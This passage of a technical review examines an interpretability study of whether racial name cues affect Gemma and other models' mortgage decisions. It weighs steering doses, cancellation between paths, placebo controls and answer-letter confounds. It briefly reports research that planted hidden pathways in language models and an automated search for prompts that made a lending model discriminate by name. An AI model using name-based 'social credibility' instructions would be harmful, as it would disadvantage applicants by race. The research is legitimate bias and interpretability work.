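| Remove the raising path | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Remove both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing only the raising path makes the model deny the loan to the applicant with the Black-associated name. Removing both paths leaves the decision unchanged, as does erasing the racial difference before it reaches them. Erasing the difference at an early layer would therefore give the same result as in a model that ignores race. To reveal the cancellation, an intervention has to affect one path and leave the other intact.

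Cancellation can also fail under steering. Suppose the raising path can add at most 0.8. If someone adds four times the racial difference to the application with the White-associated name, the margin becomes 0.3 − 2.0 + 0.8 = −0.9, and the model denies the loan. Steering could thus reverse decisions in a model whose ordinary decisions are equal, because the raising path can no longer fully offset the lowering path when the added difference is large.

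Researchers first found evidence that transformers contain opposing parts when they disabled one component and others made up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete factual statements, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and late feed-forward blocks, which had been lowering that answer's logit, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit.

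Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour in several model families after disabling single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. This compensation, called self-repair, was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the loss. They attributed perhaps 30 per cent of it to normalisation alone. Disabling a head tends to shorten the state, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains.

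Self-repair does not by itself explain equal decisions, because no part of the model is disabled when it processes an ordinary application. McGrath and colleagues distinguish self-repair from erasure with a toy equation, y = x + f, in which f is a later component's response to a signal x. In erasure, f is always −x, so the signal never reaches the output. In self-repair, f is zero until someone disturbs x, and then it makes up for what is missing. Equal decisions in an undisturbed model therefore require something like erasure.

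Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is in fact opposition that was there all along. They asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true, using pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the margin between "True" and "False". The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal activity (λ = 1) to their activity on the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer:

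E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative for a "counterweight", whose contribution rises as the main signal weakens. Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the signal. The response was close to a straight line between the two extremes, which fits a component that constantly opposes the signal better than one that switches on when something breaks. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B normally opposed the correct answer by 2.1 logits, but supported it by 3.9 when the researchers pushed the main signal far enough in reverse. Base models showed the same response, so instruction training is not needed to produce it. But Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be lower elsewhere.

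Researchers still disagree about the best-known example of self-repair, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing the three main heads changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They describe the backups as dormant, and prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until someone removes the main one. Ahmad and colleagues, whose intervention could reach ten heads in this circuit, found that seven were counterweights already active in the intact model. The other three may include true backups.

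These experiments make cancellation plausible, but none of them involved demographic signals. In the true-or-false task, the opposing components offset only part of the main signal, and the models still answered correctly. Cancellation in the mortgage study would require the opposing paths to balance almost exactly, at least on average. Training that penalises unequal answers could produce such a balance, but it is less clear why pretraining would. Removing the components that respond to the name, one at a time and in groups, would test whether cancellation explains the result. If no removal produced a gap in decisions, cancellation would be unlikely.

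### A difference that comes too late

The racial difference is largest near the end of the network, when the decision may already be mostly computed. A large enough change along the read-out direction can still reverse the decision, even at the last layer. A difference at the last token comes too late only in that the remaining layers no longer turn it towards the read-out direction.

The limit is stricter for the tokens of the applicant's name, because a change there still has to reach the last token through a later attention block. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector to the tokens of two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama-3.1-8B which sentence had received more. Accuracy was 83 per cent when the vector was added at layer 3, but averaged 47 per cent across layers 15 to 30, no better than guessing. They explain that the signal needs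 enough layers to reach the answer before later processing weakens it.

The layers where a difference is largest are also not always the ones where it affects the output most. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) measured how much disturbed inputs changed each layer's state and how well restoring that layer's normal state (patching) recovered the correct output. In the two models with the most reliable patching results, restoration tended to help least in the layers that changed most.

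Gemma fits this pattern, since steering reverses decisions in the middle layers and has little effect in the late ones. Adding the late difference back at layer 24 also reverses decisions, so it can still influence them. But lateness can't fully explain why the two applicants get equal decisions, because their states already differ at layers 18 to 24, where steering works. Something else must explain why that earlier difference has no measurable effect at its natural strength.

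### Use only in some contexts

A model may use demographic information for some requests and not for others. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that models infer users' demographic attributes from stereotypical cues in conversation. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, then compared how such cues affect a model's internal states and its answers. They used GPT-4o to write matched pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user gave demographic hints, such as mentioning Kwanzaa or using teenage slang, and in the other the user made neutral remarks. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 50 pairs for each of nine groups.

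Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, while hints that the user was White changed them in none. For Black-associated hints, conversations with a larger internal difference also tended to produce a larger change in the films' plots, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 across the models. For White-associated hints, the correlation never exceeded 0.34.

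The internal difference in this task therefore correlates with behaviour, although the design makes that result more likely. Yan and colleagues measured the difference only at layers already identified by patching as affecting the output, and a correlation is bound to be weak when the answers hardly change. Their interventions provide stronger evidence. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting five times the component along the race direction reduced the share of race-associated films by 9 to 13 percentage points, while using a random direction had almost no effect.

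A cue's effect on recommendations also depended on the other cues in the conversation. When a user hinted at two attributes, the internal difference was roughly a weighted sum of the differences for each one, but the change in recommendations was 28 to 38 per cent smaller than the sum of the separate changes. In Llama-3-8B, replacing White-associated hints with Black-associated ones raised the share of race-stereotyped films by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed female, and by 10 points when the user seemed male. Few such interactions remained significant after statistical correction, and they differed between models.

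Informal tests of commercial models suggest a similar difference between salary advice and book recommendations. Two invented users asked the same salary question, but one mentioned Aspen and boarding school, while the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but recommended similar salaries of roughly $147,500 and $145,000. Book recommendations changed more easily, with more romance for a cheerful request that included an emoji and more science fiction and thrillers for a blunt one. The models also guessed that the cheerful user was a woman.

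These tests were small, and the emoji changed the request's tone as well as the user's apparent gender. Gemini also gave its income estimates after the salary advice, so it may not have worked them out until asked. Still, the results are consistent with models adapting to inferred identity in matters of taste, but much less where doing so would look like discrimination. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* also reports that demographic associations that barely show in behavioural tests affect the model in other tasks.

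The mortgage model's behaviour depends on its instructions too. Tripathy and Buckmann used another language model to search for underwriting instructions that would disadvantage applicants with Black-associated names, and ran the search four times. The most effective instructions told the mortgage model to consider whether the applicant's "name and regional markers" showed "social credibility". It then approved 37.6 per cent of applicants with White-associated names and 10 per cent of those with Black-associated names. The best instructions from another run also mentioned the name and produced a gap of 21.6 points. Those from the remaining two runs did not mention names and produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points. Much of the largest gap may therefore come from telling the model to judge people by their names, rather than from a bias that emerges under neutral instructions.

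A fair test of context would keep the model and names fixed and vary only the task. If μ affected film recommendations but not loans, the model would be using the same information selectively. If it affected neither, context would not explain why the loan decisions were unchanged.

### A by-product without demographic content

The difference might also come from processing different names, without containing any information about race. The within-race placebo is evidence against the simplest form of this idea, but μ could still reflect some other difference between the two lists of names, such as class. The film study has a similar problem because a mention of Kwanzaa introduces a topic as well as a hint about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

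Even a vector with no demographic content could reverse decisions by favouring one answer in general. Hahami and colleagues found such a general shift when they asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected a thought injected into its internal states. At the strongest dose, adding vectors at the first layer raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 logits. The same vectors raised it by 3.22 logits on questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the first increase need not reflect detection.

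The equivalent check for lending would add μ to unrelated questions with "A" and "B" as the possible answers. If this shifted the model toward "B" just as much, the reversals from approval to denial would not be evidence of a link between race and creditworthiness. A vector that changed only loan decisions, and still changed them when built from explicit statements of race, would be hard to dismiss as a by-product.

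### What each account predicts

Patching can distinguish these accounts only if it replaces just part of the computation. Replacing all of one applicant's states at a layer with the matched applicant's reproduces the matched applicant's decision, so it cannot create an average gap when decisions are already equal. The predictions below are therefore for patching a single component, such as one attention head, and erasing the group direction at a single layer. The base version of Gemma-3-12B approves every application, so margins are more useful than decisions for the base-model comparison.

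Most of the accounts are consistent with steering reversing some decisions, so a high flip rate is weak evidence for any one over the others. Unlike most of the others, the cancellation account predicts that removing a group signal can create a consistent gap where none existed.

| Account | Steering | Cross-layer steering | Patching | Erasure | Base-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the read-out direction | No effect at natural strength; possible flips at large doses | Flips if the vector lies partly along the target layer's read-out direction | No change | No change | Gap only if training turned the read-out away from the difference |
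| Too small | Margin shifts in proportion to dose, or suddenly at the edge of a plateau | Same as steering at an equal dose | Small, consistent shift in margin, or none on a plateau | Small, consistent shift in margin, or none on a plateau | Gap only if the difference or its effect was larger before training |
| Averages out | Margins move in opposite directions for different applicants | Same as steering | Repeatable shifts in both directions | Individual margins change; the average does not | No distinctive prediction |
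| Cancelled by another path | Little effect at low doses; flips if one path saturates | Flips if the vector affects one path more than the other | Gap opens if the patch affects only one path | Gap opens between the paths; no change before both | Gap if instruction training added the opposing path |
| Too late | Works at earlier layers, not at late ones | Late vector works at an earlier layer | Effect at early layers only | Effect at early layers only | No distinctive prediction |
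| Used only in some contexts | Effect depends on the task or instructions | Same as steering | Effect only where the model uses the signal | Gap shrinks only where the model uses the signal | Gaps in more contexts if training restricted the use |
| By-product | No more effect than a matched placebo vector | No more effect than a late placebo vector | No more effect than swapping matched names within a group | No more effect than erasing a matched placebo direction | Similar difference and no gap in either model |

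## Steering with the group difference: dose, layer and direction

The main evidence that the racial difference inside Gemma can affect lending decisions comes from steering with a method called contrastive activation addition. Tripathy and Buckmann take the group difference vector μ from a layer, multiply it by α (0, 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 or 40), and add it back at the same layer while the model processes an application. Adding μ pushes the state towards the average for Black-associated names, and subtracting it does the opposite.

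### What happened to 32 approvals

The experiment uses 100 randomly chosen pairs of applications. Without steering, the model approved 32 of the applicants with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann then steered at every second layer from 0 to 46 and measured the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed. When they added μ to the 32 approved applications with White-associated names, α = 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials at layers 18 to 24. In early and late layers, steering had little effect at any dose.

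Thirty-two approvals is a small sample, but the effect is large enough to be clear anyway. If all 32 flipped, the exact 95 per cent interval for the true flip rate would run from 89 to 100 per cent, because a true rate of 89 per cent would produce 32 flips out of 32 only about one time in 40. With 31 flips the interval would start at 84 per cent, and with 30 at 79 per cent. These intervals assume the applications are independent, although they share 15 names and a single template. The results show that the vector reliably flips decisions on this form, but not whether it would do so on other forms.

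The paper's steering formula does not specify whether the vector is added only at the last token or at every token of the prompt, which matters for judging the size of the intervention. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated μ at the last token, so adding it at the tokens for the income or the county would introduce a difference that swapping names does not produce there. It would also give later layers more positions from which they could pick up the difference.

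### Forty times the natural difference

The dose is the length of the vector that steering adds, α‖μ‖. At α = 1, steering changes the state by as much as swapping a White-associated name for a Black-associated one does on average. The study did not test this strength, and its smallest α above 0 was 5. At layer 24, μ is about 1 per cent as long as the state, so α = 40 adds a vector 40 per cent as long as the state. If the added vector is at right angles to the state, it turns the state by about 22 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees for the natural difference. The 22-degree turn is close to the 20 degrees that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim needed to make another Gemma model write recognisably feminine text.

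A simple linear model shows what a flip at such a dose can mean. Suppose μ at natural strength lowers the decision margin by 0.1, and an approved application has a margin of 2:

M(α) = 2 − 0.1α

Swapping the name leaves a margin of 1.9, and steering at α = 10 leaves 1.0, so the applicant gets the loan in both cases. At α = 40 the margin is −2.0, and the model denies the loan. This imaginary model has no mechanism that suppresses race. Each unit of dose lowers the margin by 0.1, the same amount as swapping the name, so the decision flips only above α = 20. A flip at a large dose is therefore compatible with a tiny natural effect, and does not by itself show that the model is suppressing a strong one.

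In a linear model, the flip rate at a given dose is the share of approvals whose margins are smaller than the shift. This allows a rough comparison with the parity results. Suppose the margins of approved applications are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and α = 40 is just enough to flip them all. The natural difference would then flip one in 40. Of the 409 approved applicants with White-associated names in the full set of 1,500 pairs, about ten would lose the loan if their names changed, and nobody would gain one. The actual difference was two, with a confidence interval extending to about 11. A linear effect large enough to explain the steering result could therefore have gone undetected in the comparison of decisions, but only narrowly. It could have been missed more easily if few approvals have margins close to zero.

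A vector can also steer a model strongly at a large dose and have almost no effect at the strength that occurs naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They scrambled the worked examples in a prompt so that they no longer showed the model what the task was, then added the vector to restore the right answer. As a reference, they copied the last token's states from the unscrambled prompt into every layer from the steered one onwards. In a Qwen model, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts and produced 54 per cent of the reference effect. In a Llama model, it was 26 times as long and produced 82 per cent. Shortened to the natural length, the vectors produced less than 2 per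 cent in both models. Shih and colleagues had picked one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. The mortgage study's α = 40 lies between their two multiples.

A straight line only approximates the effect of the dose, α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses mathematically how next-token probabilities change with α. It finds that as α grows, tokens unrelated to the target can start to lose probability while target tokens are still gaining it.

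Steering at α = 1, 2 and 3 and recording the change in the margin would show what μ does to ordinary decisions. Flips would be rare at these doses, but the average change over 1,500 pairs could be estimated precisely, especially in a number format with finer steps than BFloat16. The existing data could also help test whether the response is linear. If it is, the dose at which each of the 32 approvals flips should be proportional to its original margin. If they all flip at about the same dose whatever their margins, the state has more likely crossed some boundary.

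### Why only the middle layers respond

Tripathy and Buckmann explain the pattern across layers by saying that the vectors become effective once the model has amplified the racial signal, and that the late layers have learned to ignore it. The first claim does not fit the timing, because steering already works at layer 18 and, by their own account, the divergence only begins to grow at layer 24.

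Longer steering vectors are not generally more effective either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the internal difference and the success of steering. Consistency may matter more, since *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs of prompts pointed in similar directions. Calculating this similarity at each layer of Gemma would be easy with 1,500 pairs, and might explain why the middle layers respond.

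In the early layers, the dose may simply have been too small. If μ is very short, multiplying it by 40 still gives a small dose. If layer 0 is the embedding, μ is exactly zero there, so the dose is zero whatever the multiplier.

Steering fails in the late layers even at a dose that flips decisions at layer 24. At layer 46, μ is again about 1 per cent as long as the state, so α = 40 again adds about 40 per cent of the state's length. The failure follows almost directly from output parity. Equal average margins mean that μ is at right angles to the read-out direction at the last layer. Only two layers remain after layer 46, so μ should be nearly at right angles there too, and multiplying it by 40 still moves the margin very little. The late-layer result therefore adds little to the finding that average decisions are equal, and it isn't independent evidence that the model has learned to ignore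 race.

If the natural difference at layer 24 lowered the margin by 0.1 and nothing later offset this, the loss would have to appear in the last token's state by layer 46. Adding 40 times μ there should then lower the margin by about 4 and flip the same approvals, but it does not. The response at layer 24 may be far from linear, with a natural effect much smaller than 0.1. Alternatively, something between the two layers may offset the effect, such as information that later attention blocks fetch from the name's tokens. Such cancellation by another path is the only reading of these results that comes close to what Tripathy and Buckmann mean by suppression. Testing low doses at layer 24 would distinguish the two explanations. If the slope of the margin against dose were close to zero, that would suggest non-linearity, while a clearly negative slope would suggest an offset.

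### The asymmetry

Tripathy and Buckmann ran the experiment on four kinds of application, always adding μ to those with White-associated names and subtracting it from those with Black-associated names. They conclude that the model's hidden bias is asymmetric, because only one of the four produced many flips. Whether this is surprising depends on what a symmetric model would do. If μ lowers the margin and the read-out is linear, the four cases should come out as follows:

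| Application | Vector added | Margin | Flips expected | Flips in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated name, approved | +μ | Falls | To denial | Almost all, at layers 18–24 and α = 40 |
| Black-associated name, approved | −μ | Rises | None | Unclear, probably few |
| White-associated name, denied | +μ | Falls | None | Few |
| Black-associated name, denied | −μ | Rises | To approval | Far fewer than for White-associated approvals |

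In its table of conditions, the study treats approvals with Black-associated names as the mirror image of approvals with White-associated names, and says that symmetric treatment should produce similar flip rates in both. This is wrong under a linear read-out, because subtracting μ from an approved application moves it further from denial. Similar flip rates would be a bad sign, since they would mean that the vector causes denials whether it is added or subtracted. The correct comparison is between approvals that +μ turns into denials and denials that −μ turns into approvals. The paper makes that comparison in its later discussion, so the contrast that needs explaining is between the first and last rows.

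The simplest explanation is that the denials lie further from the threshold than the approvals. Gemma denied about 73 per cent of all applications, and some applicants had credit scores below 350, so many denials must not have been close. If α = 40 shifts every margin by 4 in one direction or the other, an approval with a margin of 2 becomes a denial at −2, but a denial with a margin of −6 only rises to −2 and stays a denial. The flip rates would then be very different even though the model responds identically to both signs.

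If almost no denials flipped, distance from the decision threshold probably can't be the full explanation. The model approved one more applicant with a White-associated name than with a Black-associated name, so in at least one pair it approved the applicant with the White-associated name and denied the other. The denied applicant was presumably close to the threshold, so a modest dose of −μ should have been enough for an approval. The paper says only that steering was "a lot less effective" here, which is consistent with a few such denials flipping.

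A second possibility is that a large disturbance pushes the model towards denial regardless of its direction. This would add to the effect of +μ and work against the effect of −μ. The two parts can be separated by steering the same application both ways. If ΔM(+α) and ΔM(−α) are the changes in its margin, then

directional part = ½ [ΔM(+α) − ΔM(−α)]

general part = ½ [ΔM(+α) + ΔM(−α)]

For example, if +μ lowers a margin by 6 and −μ raises it by 2, the directional part of the effect is −4 and the general part is −2. Adding +μ to an approval with a margin of 2 lowers it to −4, which flips the decision. Adding −μ to a denial at −3 raises it only to −1, so it remains a denial. No application in the mortgage study received both signs.

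The next best evidence is the second row of the table. Approved applicants with Black-associated names are nearly the same applicants as those with White-associated names. In the full set, 397 of the 407 have a partner who was also approved, so comparing the first two rows comes close to testing both signs on one application. If −μ also turned the approvals in the second row into denials, general damage would be a good explanation for the main result; otherwise, damage alone could not be the cause.

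The paper is unclear on this point. It plots the four cases in a grid, but its text describes both the top-right and bottom-right panels as denials with Black-associated names steered towards White. One of them, presumably the top-right, must show the approvals. The text reports no significant flips towards approval in that panel, but applications that were already approved could not flip that way. A later passage says that steering in Gemma works best on approvals with White-associated names, which implies that fewer approvals with Black-associated names flipped and that the direction of μ matters.

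Tripathy and Buckmann favour the third explanation, that instruction tuning taught the model non-linear associations between race and creditworthiness. Some non-linearity is likely at this dose, but it could come from a path that saturates or from the edge of a plateau, and neither has to involve race or instruction tuning. Researchers should plot changes in margin instead of flips before theorising about what training taught the model, because this would remove the effect of distance from the threshold.

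### Two other models

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct also responds to steering, but in its later layers and mostly for applicants with Black-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann call this the exact opposite of the asymmetry in Gemma, a description that fits two different results. Subtracting μ moves the model's representation towards the White average. If this turned denials into approvals, it raises the margin in Qwen as it appears to in Gemma, and the difference may only be that more of Qwen's denials are near the approval threshold. If it turned approvals into denials, it makes Qwen less willing to lend. The vectors would then have opposite effects in the two models, and it would be hard to describe both as the same learned prejudice.

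In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering produced no reliable flips. In the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model was more likely to produce something other than an answer. Coherence often suffers as the dose rises, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same for uniform steering of the much larger Qwen3.6-27B.

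Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama's failure is due to its smaller size. That seems doubtful, because *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurable shift in the same Llama model's answers to multiple-choice questions with a multiplier of 0.8. The comparison is loose, since that steering vector came from different prompts. A more likely cause is that the same list of multipliers produces different doses in different models. If μ is 2 per cent as long as the state in one model, α = 40 adds a vector 80 per cent as long as the state. Choosing α separately for each model and layer, so that the added vector is always the same fraction of the state's length, would make the three models comparable.

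### Would another vector have done the same?

An experiment that flips decisions with μ needs to show that other vectors of the same size would not. The mortgage study includes some of the necessary controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests | In the mortgage study |
|---|---|---|
| Within-race placebo at equal α | Any two sets of names would do | Yes, but at a smaller dose |
| Within-race placebo at equal length | The same, with the dose held constant | Not reported |
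| Random vectors of equal length | Any large disturbance would do | Not reported |
| Difference between two counties or credit brackets, at equal length | Any difference between applications would do | Not reported |
| Both signs on the same application | Steering causes denial in either direction | Only on separate applications |
| Combined probability of "A" and "B" | The model no longer answers the question | Yes |
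| Swapped answer letters | The vector favours a letter, not a decision | Not reported |

The within-race placebo vectors flipped far fewer approvals than μ did, but they were also much shorter, and the study compares them at the same values of α. Suppose a placebo vector is one-fifth as long as μ. At α = 40 it then adds only as much as μ does at α = 8. Even if it pointed in exactly the same direction as μ, it would lower the margin in the linear example by 0.8 instead of 4, and most approvals would survive. The lower flip rate could reflect the smaller dose, the different direction, or both. To hold the dose constant, the placebo needs a larger multiplier:

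α_placebo = α · ‖μ‖ / ‖μ_placebo‖

Without that adjustment, the placebo is not evidence that the direction of μ has a special effect on lending.

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. By luck alone, μ would flip more decisions than each of 19 random vectors one time in 20. This test is easy to pass, because a random vector has almost none of its length along any direction that the model uses. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen model, the steering vector produced 54 per cent of the reference effect and a random vector of the same length produced 18 per cent. But three other meaningful vectors of that length, one of them built for a different task, produced between 61 and 67 per cent. In Llama, the steering vector produced 82 per cent and none of the comparison vectors exceeded 9 per cent. So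 whether a vector has a specific effect varies between models, and comparing it with random vectors alone can wrongly suggest that its effect is specific.

For mortgages, the natural comparison vectors come from the other facts on the form. Steering with the difference between two counties with similar approval rates, scaled to the length of μ, would show whether just any property of an applicant can cause denials at this dose. Steering with the difference between neighbouring credit brackets would help readers judge how strong μ's effect is, because credit scores do affect Gemma's ordinary decisions. For example, μ might move the margin a tenth as much as a credit-score vector of equal length.

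The combined probability of the two answers matters because the study blocks all other tokens, so it records a decision even from a model that has stopped making sense. If "A" has a probability of 2 per cent, "B" has 3 per cent and the rest goes to gibberish, the study records a denial. Tripathy and Buckmann also plot this sum for Gemma and report no collapse like the one in Llama. Even when the sum is high, the model could be answering "B" with confidence regardless of the application. Checking whether steered margins still rise with credit scores would settle that.

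### A decision or a letter

In the mortgage prompt, "B" always means denial, so a vector that raises the score of the letter "B" would produce the same answers as one that shifts the model's decision toward denial.

Gao and colleagues tested for this confusion in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether behaviour in a given setting was taboo, normal or expected. The researchers built steering vectors from prompts that labelled these answers A, B and C, then applied the same vectors to new questions with the letters reassigned. With the original letters, steering raised the score of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. With reassigned letters, the vectors still pushed the models towards the old letters, by 3.00 to 4.13, while their effect on the intended meaning ranged from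 −0.97 to 2.18. Testing only with the original letters would have greatly overstated the vectors' control over moral judgement.

Two details suggest that the problem may be smaller in the mortgage study. The pull towards letters grew with depth: halfway through the network, meaning was slightly ahead, and letters led clearly three-quarters of the way through. Gemma's sensitive layers are between 38 and 50 per cent of the way through. Also, Gao and colleagues' vectors came from pairs of prompts with different correct answers, so a preference for one letter was part of the difference. In the mortgage study, 1,478 of the 1,500 pairs received the same decision, which leaves much less of a letter preference for μ to pick up. Against this, the study reads μ after the model has seen which letter means what. When Gao and colleagues took their vectors from a point before the answer options, the pull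 towards letters fell by 98 per cent. Qwen's sensitive layers are also later ones, so its result needs this control more than Gemma's does. (Letters don't always win: on a different dataset of moral judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning.)

Swapping the letters would require only one change to the mortgage prompt. If +μ still caused denials when "A" meant deny, the letter could not explain the denials.

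A preference for one letter can also make steering look inconsistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests on two chat models in which steering moved a significant share of inputs the wrong way, partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens. Braun and colleagues also found that the effects of steering varied widely between inputs and were often the reverse of those intended. Compared with these results, flipping almost all of 32 approvals is unusually uniform. Either μ is a direction the model responds to very consistently, or the dose is so large that differences between applicants no longer matter. Margins at lower doses would show whether some applicants move the other way.

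### When the steered state lies outside the normal range

No one has shown that an ordinary application turns Gemma's state by 22 degrees along μ. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) goes further and presents evidence that no prompt produces the steered states. Since it can't test every prompt, the paper tries to reconstruct a matching one from the state, and also tries long prompts full of examples. But an exact match is a very strict requirement. Even a state steered at α = 1 might fail it while being almost indistinguishable from a natural one, so the result doesn't show which doses are too large.

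It matters whether the later layers process the steered state in their usual way. In Grant and colleagues' toy network, adding the average difference between two classes flipped one decision through a unit that no natural input activates. When they moved the steered state to the nearest point within the range of natural states, the unit switched off and the decision no longer flipped. Researchers could apply the same correction to Gemma, using the states of real applicants with Black-associated names to define the range. Grant and colleagues also describe edits that seem harmless in one context but change behaviour in another. In an extended version of the toy network, the same edit produced either the expected answer or an unrelated third one, depending on a separate input that would not normally have this effect. A steered mortgage model might also respond unusually to incomes or counties,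 which is another reason to check how it treats the rest of the application.

Measuring how far a steered state is from natural ones does not show whether the intervention worked through an unusual pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and could activate only under intervention, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway typically produced states closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded without one. In all four models, a distance measure did worse than guessing at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway.

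A test on neurons downstream of the intervention worked better. Liu and Chen recorded each of these neurons' range of activity on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test was good at identifying interventions that relied on planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges.

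They also applied the test to the unmodified models, adding average differences between classes at up to five times their natural size. The results are fairly reassuring for steering, since abnormal neuron activity supplied more than a typical margin in at most 0.2 per cent of the successful cases. But the test caught fewer than 3 per cent of planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal. A multiplier of five is also far below 40, although the two can't be compared exactly without knowing how long each vector is relative to the state.

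The same test could be run on Gemma. The study's data include more than 2,000 ordinary denials, enough to establish each neuron's normal range when the model denies an application. If the 32 approvals still became denials with the later neurons held to those ranges, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the size of the dose. If the flips disappeared, μ could still control the decision, as Liu and Chen point out for interventions of this kind, but the experiment would reveal little about how Gemma decides on real applications.

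## Cross-layer steering: testing whether late differences still carry a decision signal

The racial difference in Gemma's internal states is largest in the late layers, where steering with it changes almost no decisions. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between the layer where a concept is easiest to read and the layer where steering works best. Tripathy and Buckmann consider two explanations for Gemma. The late difference may be "computational noise" that builds up as the model processes different names and has no bearing on the loan, or it may be information about race that the model keeps amplifying but has learned not to use. To distinguish between these, they introduced cross-layer steering, which takes the group difference vector μ from a late layer and adds it at a middle layer, where steering does change decisions.

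### Late vectors at layer 24

The late vectors came from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46. Tripathy and Buckmann added each one at layer 24, with multipliers α of up to 40, to the same 32 approved applications with White-associated names that they had used for ordinary steering. For a source layer S, the steered state is

h̃(24) = h(24) + α μ(S)

They divided the resulting flip rate F by the flip rate of layer 24's own vector at the same α, and called this ratio the effectiveness of the late vector:

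E(S, α) = F(μ(S) at layer 24, α) / F(μ(24) at layer 24, α)

Layer 46's vector turned all 32 approvals into denials at α = 10, while layer 24's own vector needed α = 40 to flip almost all of them. The other late vectors also worked at fairly low multipliers, and the effectiveness ratio rose above 1, particularly for layers 44 and 46.

The size of the ratio is hard to interpret. If layer 24's own vector flips 4 of the 32 approvals at α = 10, the ratio for layer 46 is 8. If it flips only 2, the ratio is 16, although the late vector's effect is unchanged. At α = 40 both vectors flip nearly everything, so the ratio must be close to 1 however different their strengths are. Comparing the lengths at which each vector flips half the approvals would be more useful.

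### The argument for suppression

Tripathy and Buckmann reason that adding noise at layer 24 should not change decisions. The late vectors did change decisions when added there, so the late difference is not noise. They also changed more decisions than layer 24's own vector at equal α, so the growth of μ between the middle and late layers amplifies a signal that matters for lending. But steering with the same vectors in the late layers does little, so the model must have learned to ignore the signal there. On this account, the model can treat applicants equally even as its internal states for them move further apart.

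Testing the claim about amplification requires comparing vectors at equal strength, which equal α does not ensure, and testing the claim about learning requires evidence of what training changed. The experiment can support the first conclusion, that the late difference is more than noise, although a missing control weakens that support.

### What the later layers contribute

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the difference at layer 46 is the difference at layer 24 plus everything that the layers in between added differently for the two groups:

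μ(46) = μ(24) + d

d = Σ [Δa(ℓ) + Δf(ℓ)], for ℓ = 25 to 46

Here Δa and Δf are the average differences between the groups in what the attention and feed-forward blocks add. The equation is exact, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. (Gemma 3 normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream, a feature that Gahtan and colleagues examined by switching it off. The equation still holds if a and f stand for the normalised outputs.)

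Adding μ(46) at α = 10 is therefore the same as adding 10μ(24) and 10d. Ordinary steering at α = 10 adds only 10μ(24), so any further effect depends on d. This effect may occur because d points in a direction to which the model responds more strongly, which would support the amplification account, or just because d has a large norm.

### Equal multipliers, unequal doses

The vector from layer 46 has a length of about 1,200. Take the invented lengths from the earlier illustration, 100 for μ(24) and 10,000 for the state at layer 24. The doses come out as follows, with the last column showing how far the added vector turns the state if the two are at right angles:

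| Vector added at layer 24 | α | Length added | Share of the state's length | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 24's own | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 6° |
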